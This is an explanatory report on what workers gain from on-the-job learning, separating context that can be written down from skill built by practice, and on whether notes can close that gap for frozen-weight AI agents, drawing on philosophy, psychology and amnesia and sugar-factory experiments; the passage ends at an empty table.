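# Context and skill in on-the-job learning, and which of them AI agents lack

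## What workers learn on a job and why it matters for AI agents

On-the-job learning is the improvement people make at their work in the weeks and months after they start it. Part of what they gain is context, which is knowledge of one workplace that a person could state and a newcomer could look up, such as its conventions, its products and what a particular manager likes. They also gain skill, which is the ability, acquired through practice, to do a task well, including in cases that no instruction covers. People gain the two together at work, and for most purposes nobody has needed to separate them.

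An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model inside most agents stops changing once its maker releases it, but the agent can still read and write notes. Good notes might do for an agent what months on the job do for a person if that experience mainly provides context, but they may fall well short if it mainly builds skill.

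GitLab, which sells software-development tools and publishes its staff handbook, sets out how quickly it expects new support engineers to progress. According to its *Support Learning & Training*, a new engineer needs about six weeks for the onboarding modules and typically sends a first reply to a customer between the 28th and 38th day. Engineers who join above the junior grade are expected to handle one or two tickets a week in the first month, four or five in the third, and five or six by the sixth. The expected load therefore roughly triples by the third month and then grows slowly. These figures are guidelines rather than measurements, and GitLab cautions that metrics cannot determine an engineer's growth.

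Much of what she learns in those three months is context, including the six phases into which GitLab divides the life of a ticket and the team's common workflows. GitLab's *Support Hybrid Learning Path Checkpoint*, a list new staff can use to check their progress, includes knowing who the customers are and why they use the product. All of this can be written down, and GitLab has written down much of it.

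Suppose a customer writes to a new support engineer that the site has been slow since an upgrade. The documentation lists the logs, but she has to work out for herself which one to open first for this customer, notice that the customer's account of the upgrade doesn't fit the error message, and decide when to stop digging and ask for a call. These are skills, and she may be bad at them in her fifth week and much better in her twelfth. GitLab plans for this improvement. The company says it believes in learning by doing, and it asks new engineers to join four or five pairing sessions a week, in which two people work on tickets together. Each newcomer also has an experienced colleague as a "buddy", whose duties, according to GitLab's *Support Onboarding Buddy*, include encouraging her to take tickets outside her comfort zone.

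A small part of what a new hire gains on the job is neither context nor skill. On her second day, GitLab generates a request for the access rights her role needs, if a template for that role exists. Until someone grants them, she cannot resolve some tickets, however much she knows. Her progress checklist also includes meeting teammates for coffee. Colleagues who know her will presumably answer her questions faster and check her work less. She then gets more done, even though she may not have learned anything new about the product or become better at diagnosis.

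All that pairing does not prove that the handbook is not enough to teach the job. GitLab (2022) recommends pairing to its engineering teams partly because it spares new engineers from poring over documentation, so pairing is a quicker way to pass on context as well as a form of practice. We can't tell just from watching a newcomer improve whether she is getting context or practice. Some of what she learns may also be tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words and perhaps without being able to.

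### Weights, context windows and notes

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well and, in later stages, does tasks well. The weights store what the model has learned about grammar, law or the Python programming language. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's model Claude, calls this parametric memory.

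A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. An agent built on such a model is called a frozen-weight agent, and it can receive anything new about a customer or a codebase only as text or as a tool it can run. Researchers are working on alternatives. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model with 27 billion weights that can adjust its own weights, which they tested by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair. Continual learning means improving through experience after release, whether the improvement is stored in notes or in changed weights, although many writers use the term only for changed weights.

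A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. "Context" here means any text, so a window may contain no workplace context. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a current model. Anthropic compares that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

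A model can appear to learn from the text in its context window. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 an instruction and between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task, then a new case to complete. On one set of trivia questions, which the model had to answer without reference texts, it got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the window. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. If it only recognises tasks, text in the window can call up a skill the model already has but cannot give it a new one.

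Long jobs overflow even a large window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces the full text of the session so far with a summary and continues working, losing some details. To carry anything from one session to the next, the agent needs external memory, meaning notes, files or code stored outside the model and loaded into its window later. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session with a fresh window and loads into it a file of instructions written by the user and up to 200 lines of the agent's own notes. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises users to add to the instruction file when the agent makes the same mistake twice, or when a new teammate would need the same information to be productive. Longer procedures go into separate files, which the agent loads only when a task requires them. Anthropic calls these files "skills",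 but "skill files" is a safer name because a written procedure is not the kind of skill that comes with practice.

So an AI agent in the support engineer's job is like a worker who has wide general knowledge but starts every session as if it were their first day, with a folder of notes on the desk.

### Patel's saxophone

The best-known argument that the folder will not be enough comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show by tidying automatic transcripts, picking clips to post and drafting essays with him passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they did not improve. A model might start out above the average person at a task, he argued, but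 feedback from a user cannot make it better in the way an employee gets better. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise.

Patel illustrated the point with a music lesson. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into one, listening and adjusting. In his alternative, a student gets one attempt and leaves the room at the first mistake, and the teacher writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for a third. He argued that no child would ever learn this way, however good the instructions became, and that users can teach language models only this way.

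The essay also compares his human editors with the models he works with. He said his editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves and thinking hard about what the audience responds to and what excites him. Nobody had to design a separate training exercise for each part of their job, which is roughly what reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) would require. The models did improve within a session. When he drafted an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad, but it began to make good ones after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. It lost this grasp of his style when the session ended. He doubted that summaries would preserve what a model had learned, at least outside programming. Even in programming, he had seen Claude Code undo an optimisation they had worked hard for, because the summary left out the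 reason for it.

Patel therefore predicted that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a person would. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the problem to be solved sooner, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel returns to his example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, where he says that even an endless line of students could not together write a text that would let the next one play proficiently on the first try.

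Playing the saxophone is a clear example of skill, though an unusually physical one. Most of his other examples are less clear. What a host likes in an essay is context, because it concerns one person and the host could state much of it, though perhaps not all, if he tried. The reason for an optimisation is plainly context, and one more sentence in the summary would have preserved it. That episode shows that one note was bad, but not that notes can't do the job. The editors are harder to classify because six months in the job would have given them both context and skill. Knowing that the audience dislikes long introductions is context, while cutting a three-hour interview so that it holds attention is mostly skill.

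The same mixture of context and skill appears a year later in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026. Patel lists what an agent would have to learn about each place it works: how the organisation fits together, how to cooperate with the people and systems around it, and what the common failures are. An organisation chart and a list of known failures would cover some of this, but not how to cooperate well. Agents need weights that change with experience if most office work resembles the saxophone example, but better notes, which are far cheaper, would be enough if most of it resembles the optimisation example.

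### The share of the gap closed by notes

One way to put the question to the evidence is to give a newcomer everything the experienced worker could write down, and see how much of the difference between them disappears:

share of the gap closed by notes = (newcomer with notes − newcomer without notes) ÷ (experienced worker − newcomer without notes)

The ratio was devised for this report to put studies that count different things on one scale. At a help desk with simpler tickets than GitLab's, for example, an experienced worker might close 20 tickets a day, a newcomer 8, and a newcomer with full notes 17. The gap between the experienced worker and the newcomer without notes is 12 tickets. Full notes raise the newcomer's output by 9, so the share recovered is 9/12, or 75%.

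Studies often lack the middle figure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took issues from one of their own code repositories and timed both the people who maintained it and outside contractors. On one issue, the maintainer needed 5 minutes and the contractor 81. On another, the maintainer needed 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes before anyone could merge it. On the four issues with times for both groups, contractors were about 5 to 18 times slower. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, so the researchers compared them to a "low-context human".

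But their definition of context includes a maintainer's experience with past bugs and fluency with the code, as well as knowledge of the organisation's priorities, and fluency is closer to skill. No contractor received the maintainers' notes, so the share is unknown. In the same paper, they chose one month of work as a milestone for AI, partly because new hires begin to be worth their pay around then and an AI that could manage month-long tasks might acquire context the way new hires do. That prospect has come closer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes progress that is also getting harder to measure.

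For an agent with frozen weights, the experimenter also has to choose what represents the top of the scale. A person becomes an experienced worker by staying in the job, but the agent's model never does, so the experimenter must use either a human expert or a copy of the model with further training instead. This choice can change the result considerably.

Even when all three figures are known, the ratio can mislead. Suppose the help desk's notes leave out half the known faults and the newcomer reaches only 12 tickets. The share drops to 4/12, or 33%, although the job contains as much context as before. A low share may therefore result from incomplete notes rather than from a job with little context.

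A low share may also reflect the newcomer's inexperience. Someone who has never done support work might close 2 tickets a day without notes and 5 with them, a share of 3/18, or 17%. She mostly lacks skill in the trade, which another employer could have taught her. Patel's students, who have never held a saxophone, are at this extreme, but a model trained on a great deal of text about a trade may not be.

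Using notes takes skill too. An instruction to check the queue before restarting a server helps only an engineer who can tell from the queue whether a restart is safe. If she closes nine more tickets with the notes, her earlier practice contributed as well, but the ratio counts all nine as an effect of the notes. The three tickets she still hasn't closed also have mixed causes, since one or two may be waiting on a permission that only her manager can grant.

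## Theories of whether skill can be put into words

The help desk could add a second note on how to judge the queue before a restart, but the engineer would have to apply that note too. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether written knowledge can be enough, and psychologists, sociologists and economists have since taken up the same problem. Their theories differ on how much of a job one person can teach another in writing.

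### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true, such as that the Romans had a camp in a certain place, from knowing how to do something, such as prune a tree. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a truth or rule and then applying it. If the legend were true, a chef would have to recite a recipe to himself before he could follow it.

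Ryle's main objection is that this leads to an infinite regress. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer might recall a cooking recipe, which is a rule but useless to him. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, choosing the right rule would require consulting another, and nobody could ever begin. Applying a rule raises the same problem, because a general rule cannot cover every detail of a particular case. A soldier may accept all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy and still be a poor general, and Ryle held that no further principle could give him the ability to apply them.

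Notes can still be useful. Ryle himself mentions the maxims that Aristotle used to teach reasoning and Izaak Walton used to teach fishing. His argument shows that a worker must at some point act competently without looking anything up, but not that she must acquire that competence on this particular job. A new support engineer can already read, draw inferences and use a command line, and the regress might stop at those abilities.

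Ryle thought people learn facts and skills differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes him as writing, "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." He thought imparting was fairly sudden and inculcating was gradual. A newcomer who receives good notes should therefore improve at once, then keep improving slowly as long as she practises.

### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

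Most philosophers sided with Ryle for half a century. In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued against him that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, someone who knows how to swim knows, about some particular way of swimming, that she could swim that way herself. Part of their case is grammatical. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and the second sentence plainly reports that Mary knows a fact.

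They answer the regress by denying that people must deliberately consult what they know before they use it. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without first deciding to think about it. If calling up a fact can happen without such a decision, it needs no further know-how and the regress never starts. In Ryle's defence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that the person must still grasp the fact properly, which is the kind of success the theory was supposed to explain. Stanley later proposed that automatic mechanisms apply the right fact, and Ellen Fridland replied in *Problems with Intellectualism* that this cannot adequately explain skilful action.

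Stanley and Williamson's view also faces a simpler objection. Suppose an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that she knows the fact in the wrong way, because know-how requires a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find the phrase obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to define it precisely by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can already carry out. Someone who represents swimming in this way has the ability to perform every part of it.

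Defenders of Stanley and Williamson can accept that telling someone does not pass on such knowledge, just as a juror cannot learn from testimony everything that a witness to a murder knows about it. So the two camps agree that a written description won't teach a beginner to swim, even though they disagree about what know-how is. They can also agree that a manual will teach most adults to change a light bulb. Pavese's comparison suggests why, since a written procedure should work when the reader can already carry out each step as written. "Find the slow query" is a single step for an experienced database administrator, but a trainee may not know where to start.

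### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge". His best-known statement of the idea, from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A physicist can write down how sharply a cyclist must steer into a fall at a given speed, but cyclists don't know the formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi also thought that stated knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, because a reader needs tacit knowledge to understand the statement.

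The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it needs to be. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides it into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is context that could be written down but hasn't been. Someone may be keeping it secret, or an experienced worker may not realize that a newcomer needs to be told. Suppose every senior engineer on a support team knows that one customer's "server" is really three machines, but nobody tells the new engineer, and she loses an afternoon. One sentence would have saved her the time, and she wouldn't have needed any practice to use it.

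Somatic tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. Collins believes that scientists can in principle explain it in full. But reading a full explanation of balance doesn't teach someone to ride, so writing this knowledge down does not turn it into context. Desk work requires little somatic knowledge beyond touch-typing.

Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group. Collins says a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He says nobody can put this judgment into words "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that a scientific explanation of social life might one day change that. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins places this kind of knowledge in society itself and regards individuals as parasites on it.

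Collective knowledge is easy to confuse with context, because both concern how a particular group does things. A rule in a support team's style guide, such as never blaming the customer, is context. When a customer has deleted his own database and asks why it is gone, an engineer who has spent months with the team can tell how frank her colleagues would think it right to be. That ability is closer to skill, even though she learns it more from being around them than from repeated practice. If Collins is right, a capable outsider who had read every rule would still misjudge some new cases. He wrote this before today's language models existed. They train on an enormous amount of what groups have written, and it isn't obvious how much collective knowledge they pick up from it.

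All three usually occur together, and they feel the same to the learner because in each case she has to find someone who knows. Collins admits that he conflated them in his earlier work, including a study of scientists learning to build a laser. A newcomer's dependence on her colleagues is therefore weak evidence that what she learns from them could not be written down.

### The cost of writing things down

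The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray went further in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), arguing that much supposedly tacit knowledge is merely expensive to record. People write down what they know when the benefit exceeds the cost, and the benefit depends on how many others will read it and how long it will stay true. Suppose an engineer spends four hours writing up a fault, and the note saves each new hire half an hour. The firm recovers that time after eight hires. If it hires two people a year and replaces its product every two years, only four hires will use the note, so the firm is right not to have it written.

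The three economists also pointed out that a group may stop mentioning its manual because everyone has absorbed it. An outside observer then sees people coordinating without instructions and assumes their knowledge is tacit. The economists accepted that some knowledge might be impossible to put into words, but set it aside as of little interest to economics.

If this view is right, notes should close more of the gap as an employer spends more on them. People should also write more down when the costs fall, as they do if AI agents can draft their own notes and thousands of copies of an agent can read the same file. The view explains Collins's relational knowledge well. It is less convincing about the rest, because anything whose complete description would never end can be called "too costly to write down". Testing the view would mean paying for much better notes and seeing whether newcomers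 who read them do better.

### How practice turns facts into rules

The psychologist John Anderson has a more detailed account of what practice adds. It is part of ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that he and his colleagues have developed over decades. *Skill Acquisition* (Anderson, 1985) describes how the mechanism worked in its predecessor, ACT\*. The model has one store for facts and another for condition-action rules, each of which specifies what to do in a certain situation.

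A clerk who has just started checking expense claims reads in the company's policy that meals over £40 require a receipt. She knows this fact but doesn't yet have a rule for checking claims, so she has to rely on methods that work in any field, such as copying the structure of a solved example. She puts an old claim next to the new one. On the new claim she sees a meal for £52, remembers the sentence about £40, looks for a receipt, finds none, and decides to send the claim back. Meanwhile, she has to hold the amount, the policy and her place on the form in working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once. If she loses any of them, she will make a mistake even though she knows the policy.

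Once she has succeeded, a process that Anderson calls knowledge compilation collapses the whole sequence into a single rule:

IF the claim includes a meal over £40 and no receipt
THEN return it and ask for the receipt

The policy is now part of the rule, so she no longer has to recall it. Each successful use strengthens the rule and makes it faster to apply. After a few months she may return such claims at a glance and have trouble quoting the policy.

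Compilation can be quick. In one of Anderson's studies, beginners wrote two short functions in the programming language LISP. The median time to type the standard opening of a function fell from 237 seconds on the first to 96 on the second, and the median number of errors in it fell from two to none. If one attempt can help this much, a job that takes months to learn presumably involves very many rules, or some that come up rarely.

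A compiled rule also helps only with the use it was formed for. McKendree and Anderson had people practise working out what pieces of LISP code would produce. Over four days their accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, and the time they needed fell from 18.2 to 10.0 seconds. Their accuracy at writing code to produce a given result, which draws on the same facts, rose only from 71% to 74%. By the same logic, a clerk who has become fast at checking claims should be little better at drafting the policy. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) cites a later study that did find some transfer, so the separation is not complete.

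Practice on one task carries over to another that shares its rules, even if the surface facts differ. Singley and Anderson taught people a text editor called EMACS for two days and then switched them to a version in which most keys did something else. On the first day after the switch, they were significantly slower than people who had stayed with normal EMACS, but they still did much better than on their own first day. After that, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. In this report's terms, the switch changed the context but not the skill, and people took about a day to learn the new context.

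This account implies that handover notes supply raw material that the reader has to compile. The choice of material still matters. Pirolli and Anderson taught students recursion, a technique in which a function calls itself. Students who read about how to write such functions finished four exercises in 57 minutes, compared with 85 minutes for those who read the usual explanation of how the functions run.

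People can misread even good instructions. Many high-school students take the "included angle" in a rule about triangles to mean any angle inside the triangle, although a diagram next to the rule shows otherwise. In one experiment, all the students read much the same text on recursion, but some also had a computer tutor that corrected them as they worked. The tutored students finished in 5.76 hours, compared with 9.01 for the others, and scored 7.6 points on the recursion part of the exam, compared with 4.8. Their gain therefore came from correction during practice, at least some of which cleared up what they had not understood from the text.

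The psychologist Gordon Logan proposed a rival explanation for the same improvement, in which people start with a general procedure, memorise the solutions to particular cases, and recall those solutions when the cases return. If Logan is right, much of what an experienced clerk has learned could in principle go into a file of past decisions, although looking up a case would be slower than remembering it. The file would help much less with a claim unlike any before it, whereas compiled rules should cover such a claim if it calls for the same steps.

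### Fast memories and slow structure

Some learning is slow, possibly because of how the brain stores experience. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) started from patients who could no longer form new memories of events but could still improve at some skills with practice. They proposed that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores individual experiences immediately. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes only a little with each experience and gradually picks up what many experiences have in common.

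They base their explanation of the division on artificial neural networks, which store everything they learn in the same set of connections. If a network changes its connections sharply to learn one new item, it damages what it learned before. It does better if it changes them slightly each time and keeps mixing new items with old ones. In the brain, the hippocampus makes this possible by holding the new memory and replaying it to the neocortex, sometimes over years. Some people with severe damage to the hippocampus lose memories going back 15 years or more.

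Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, built a simple mathematical model in which a "notebook" represents the hippocampus and a "student" represents the neocortex. The notebook stored 100 examples and could recall them accurately from the start, but it predicted new cases poorly. The student learned slowly from replays of the notebook. When the examples followed a reliable pattern, more replay always improved the student's predictions of new cases. When the examples were noisy, replay improved these predictions up to a point, then made them worse because the student began to learn the noise. When the examples were very noisy, any replay made the predictions worse.

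A folder of notes may generalise better than the model's notebook, which contained raw cases that nobody reasoned about. A support engineer who reads twenty old tickets can look for what they have in common, and her notes may state the pattern outright. The theory does predict that reading a few cases once will not produce the understanding that builds up from many varied ones. Even this is now less certain, because *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, from July 2026, cites much recent work in which people learned the structure behind a set of events within minutes, perhaps with the help of the hippocampus itself.

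### When experience produces skill

The theories so far assume that experienced workers have some skill to pass on. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as fire commanders, asked in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) when that is true. They agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition can be trusted, and they proposed two conditions instead. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not.

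Most jobs include some tasks with quick, clear feedback and some without it. A support engineer who restarts the wrong service finds out within minutes. If she guesses which customers will cancel next year, she learns the answer months later, after many other things have affected it. Practice should make her better at choosing which service to restart, but perhaps only more confident in her guesses about cancellations. Where cues are weak but real, simple formulas often predict better than experts do. A newcomer with a written formula could then outperform a veteran. In that case, the share of the performance gap closed by notes would exceed 100% or, if the veteran had no lead to begin with, be meaningless.

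Anderson's work partly supports the point about feedback. Lewis and Anderson had people play a maze-like computer game. Anderson reports that players who were told immediately when they had entered a dead end made more correct moves, but those who had to find out for themselves became better at recognising when they had gone wrong.

### Tests that could separate the theories

Ryle's dispute with Stanley and Williamson is hard to settle by experiment, because both sides expect that a manual can teach someone to change a light bulb but not to swim. The other theories lead to different predictions in at least six situations.

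| Test | One prediction | A contrary prediction |
|---|---|---|
| An employer spends far more on its notes | Newcomers keep catching up, if tacit knowledge is mostly costly to record | Gains level off well short of the experienced worker, if much of the job is skill |
| Newcomers get full notes and then practise | Most of the gain comes on reading, if they lacked only context | A first gain on reading, then a long climb in speed and accuracy, if they must compile rules |
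| Practised workers meet cases they have never seen | They do well wherever the steps are the same, if they have compiled rules | They lose most of their advantage, if they were recalling past cases |
| People who cannot form new memories of events practise a task for days | They improve, though someone must explain the task again each time, if skill has its own store | They do not improve, if the gain consists of facts and cases they can recall |
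| A skilled outsider reads every written rule and judges new borderline cases | The outsider agrees with the group, if its standards were merely unwritten until then | The outsider goes wrong until he has spent time with the group, if its standards are collective knowledge |
| Workers spend years in a job with irregular surroundings or late feedback | They judge better than newcomers who have the same facts, if practice alone builds skill | They judge no better, though they may feel surer, if skill needs regularity and prompt feedback |

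## Laboratory experiments on instruction, practice and memory loss

In 1953, surgeons treated a young man's epilepsy by removing tissue in and around the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. The patient, known as H.M., remained above average in intelligence, but from then on he forgot events soon after they happened. His case tests whether the brain stores skill separately from facts and past cases. If practice helps only by giving people facts and cases to recall, someone who cannot recall practising should not improve.

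### Improvement without memory

The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see it only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of the task and it did not feel familiar. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) later reported that he could acquire new motor skills, but could retain the route through a maze only if it was short enough to hold in mind all at once, and even then he learned it extremely slowly. A route counts as context because it can be written down as a list of turns. H.M. could therefore still gain skill but hardly any context.

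Tranel, Damasio and colleagues found the same result in a larger group when they tested 28 people with amnesia and 66 without it on keeping a pointer on a moving target. All 28 patients learned the task normally. One of them, called Boswell, had among the worst impairments ever reported in learning facts of any kind, yet he learned and retained motor skills as well as comparable healthy people.

Most office work involves little motor skill, so studies of judgment are more relevant. In *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck had people predict which of two outcomes would follow from a set of cues. Each of the four cues pointed to an outcome only some of the time, and people learned the outcome after each guess. The amnesic patients improved from chance (50% correct) to about 65%, at the same rate as the control group. A support engineer does something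 similar when she learns which symptoms tend to go with which fault.

*Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997), a review of how people learn things they have trouble stating, describes another such study, by Knowlton, Ramus and Squire. They showed patients with memory loss and a control group strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then asked them which new strings followed the same rules. The patients did nearly as well as the controls, getting 63% right against 67%, even though they were worse at recognizing the strings they had already seen, scoring 62% against 72%.

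These results do not show that skill can do without knowledge of facts. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task and could use them while he worked, though he then forgot that he had used them. He was like a worker who gets better at a job but needs the same handover every morning. Stanley and Krakauer think the case has done harm by encouraging scientists to equate skill with a kind of memory that contains no facts. Stanley and Williamson had earlier argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that.

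Facts and skills may also be stored together to some degree. Emma Gregory and colleagues studied L.S.J., a patient with amnesia who had lost a lot of factual knowledge, even in areas where she had been an expert (their abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*). She no longer knew who had made famous works of art, for example, but she still knew facts closely tied to activities she had been skilled at, including flying and driving. We would not expect this difference if memory for facts and memory for skills were strictly separate.

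The evidence is less consistent for Korsakoff's syndrome, another disorder that damages memory. According to *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, patients often learn movements as fast and as well as healthy people. On one task that required responding to a sequence of positions, however, they were slower than controls and made more errors early on. Many of the studies were small or had no control group. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* cites a study that found ten amnesic patients could still learn various skills useful in everyday life, and that recommended including such training in rehabilitation.

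H.M. kept the improvement he gained from practice but did not remember practicing. An agent with frozen weights is in almost the opposite position, because it can keep a record of everything it did but its weights do not change after training. H.M.'s case shows that practice can leave something in a person besides what they can recall, but it does not show how much of the improvement in an ordinary job comes from this.

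### A factory that people could run but not explain

The best-known experiments on this subject involve an imaginary sugar factory. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) asked people to keep the factory's sugar output at a target level by changing only the number of workers. Participants entered a number, saw how much sugar the factory made, and entered another.

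The factory followed an equation that nobody told them. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, give it for a later version in which both the workforce and the output have 12 levels:

output = 2 × workforce − previous output + noise

The noise is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1. Suppose the target is level 6. If the last output was 4, a workforce of 5 gives 10 − 4 = 6 before noise, which meets the target. If the last output was 8, the same workforce gives 2, and the manager needs a workforce of 7. The right workforce therefore depends on the last output, and a manager who hits the target by luck will usually miss it if she enters the same number again. A second version of the task used the same equation but replaced the factory with a simulated person. Participants chose how friendly to be in return, and had to keep the simulated person at the level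 "very friendly".

With practice, people became better at controlling both systems but no better at answering written questions about what the output would be after a given change. When Berry and Broadbent gave detailed instruction in the principles of the system, people's answers improved but their control did not. Many of those who had learned by practice could not say how they controlled the system, and some wrote only that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the sugar level.

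People who received these instructions ran the factory no better than people who did not, so if the instructions count as notes, they closed about zero percent of the gap. This seems to strongly support Ryle's view that a person can know all the principles and still be bad at applying them.

Later experiments weakened the result. The original questions were about what the factory would do next, while a manager only has to know what to enter next. She could do that from a memorised table of situations and responses, without knowing how the factory works. Marescaux, Luc and Karnas tested this in 1989 by giving people 60 trials of practice and then asking them, for example, what to do if they had just employed 400 workers and output was 8,000 tons. Dienes and Berry report that people answered better when the target was the one they had practised with and the situation came from their own session.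 When they saw a situation they had handled correctly before, they repeated their earlier response 57% of the time. Dienes and Fahey later found that people did no better than chance in situations they had not met.

These managers had gained mostly a set of remembered cases, which fits Logan's theory better than it fits ACT-R. The gain also looks less mysterious, because a list of cases is easy to write down.

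Another criticism is that good managers might answer questions badly because they see less of how the factory behaves. Someone who quickly brings the factory to its target then sees only a few situations, all close to the target, while a bad manager's output varies widely and so produces many more. Buchner, Funke and Berry found that people who had met more kinds of situation spent fewer trials on target but did better on the questionnaire. This difference in experience could explain why better control did not go with better answers, without assuming a second, unconscious store of knowledge.

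Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, found little evidence for the strong separation that earlier researchers had proposed between how well people control a system and what they can say about it. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* argues more generally that comparing how well people perform with how much they are aware of usually can't show whether one mental process or two produced the results.

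Even in the sugar factory task, practice eventually seems to give people knowledge they can state. When Squire and Frambach gave the task to amnesic patients, the patients did as well as healthy people in the first session but significantly worse in the second. The researchers suggested that by then the healthy people were starting to work out explicitly how the factory behaved, which the patients could not do.

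### Instructions for a partner

An employer needs to know whether what a worker says will help the next person, not whether the worker's knowledge is conscious. Stanley, Mathews and colleagues (a different Stanley) tested this in 1989. Their learners did 200 trials of the sugar or person task in blocks of ten. After every block, each learner gave complete instructions for doing the task, and the researchers passed a transcript to a partner, who tried to follow it.

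Some learners improved suddenly, but Dienes and Berry report that these learners' instructions did not help partners until about four blocks later. That is about 40 trials, or a fifth of the experiment.

The delay suggests that people could do the task before they could explain it. Their later instructions worked, so the knowledge did not stay tacit. Dienes and Berry mention a less interesting explanation for such results. People may hold many hunches that they only half trust, and leave them out when asked for instructions. On either explanation, the timing of a note matters. A support engineer who has just started to get a certain kind of ticket right may write a poor guide to it that week and a good one the following month.

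Giving instructions also helped the learners who gave them. On average, they hit the target 2.57 times in ten in the sugar task, compared with 1.97 for people who only practised. In the person task they scored 3.75, compared with 2.85. So writing handover notes may make people better at the job, even if no one reads them.

Stanley, Mathews and colleagues also trained two groups with material the experimenters had prepared. One group saw 12 correct pairs of situation and response. The other received a single rule, always to choose the level halfway between the current output and the target. Each group had 12 to 31 people, and both did significantly better than people who only practised.

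That rule is the best possible strategy, because the halfway level makes the equation produce the target. About half the time that level is a whole number, and the noise can then move the output by at most one level, which the experimenters still counted as on target. The rest of the time the manager has to round up or down, and the noise then pushes the output out of range one time in three. Someone who followed the rule perfectly would therefore be on target every time in the first case and two times in three in the second, or 8.33 times in ten on average. Someone who chose at random would be on target a little over once in ten.

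This allows an estimate of the share of the gap that notes close, using the score for perfect play in place of the experienced worker's score. For the rule in the sugar task, the share is (4.00 − 1.97) ÷ (8.33 − 1.97), or 32%. The scores in the table are from Slusarz and Sun.

| What people received | Sugar task, hits in ten | Person task, hits in ten | Share of the gap closed, sugar | Share of the gap closed, person |
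|---|---|---|---|---|
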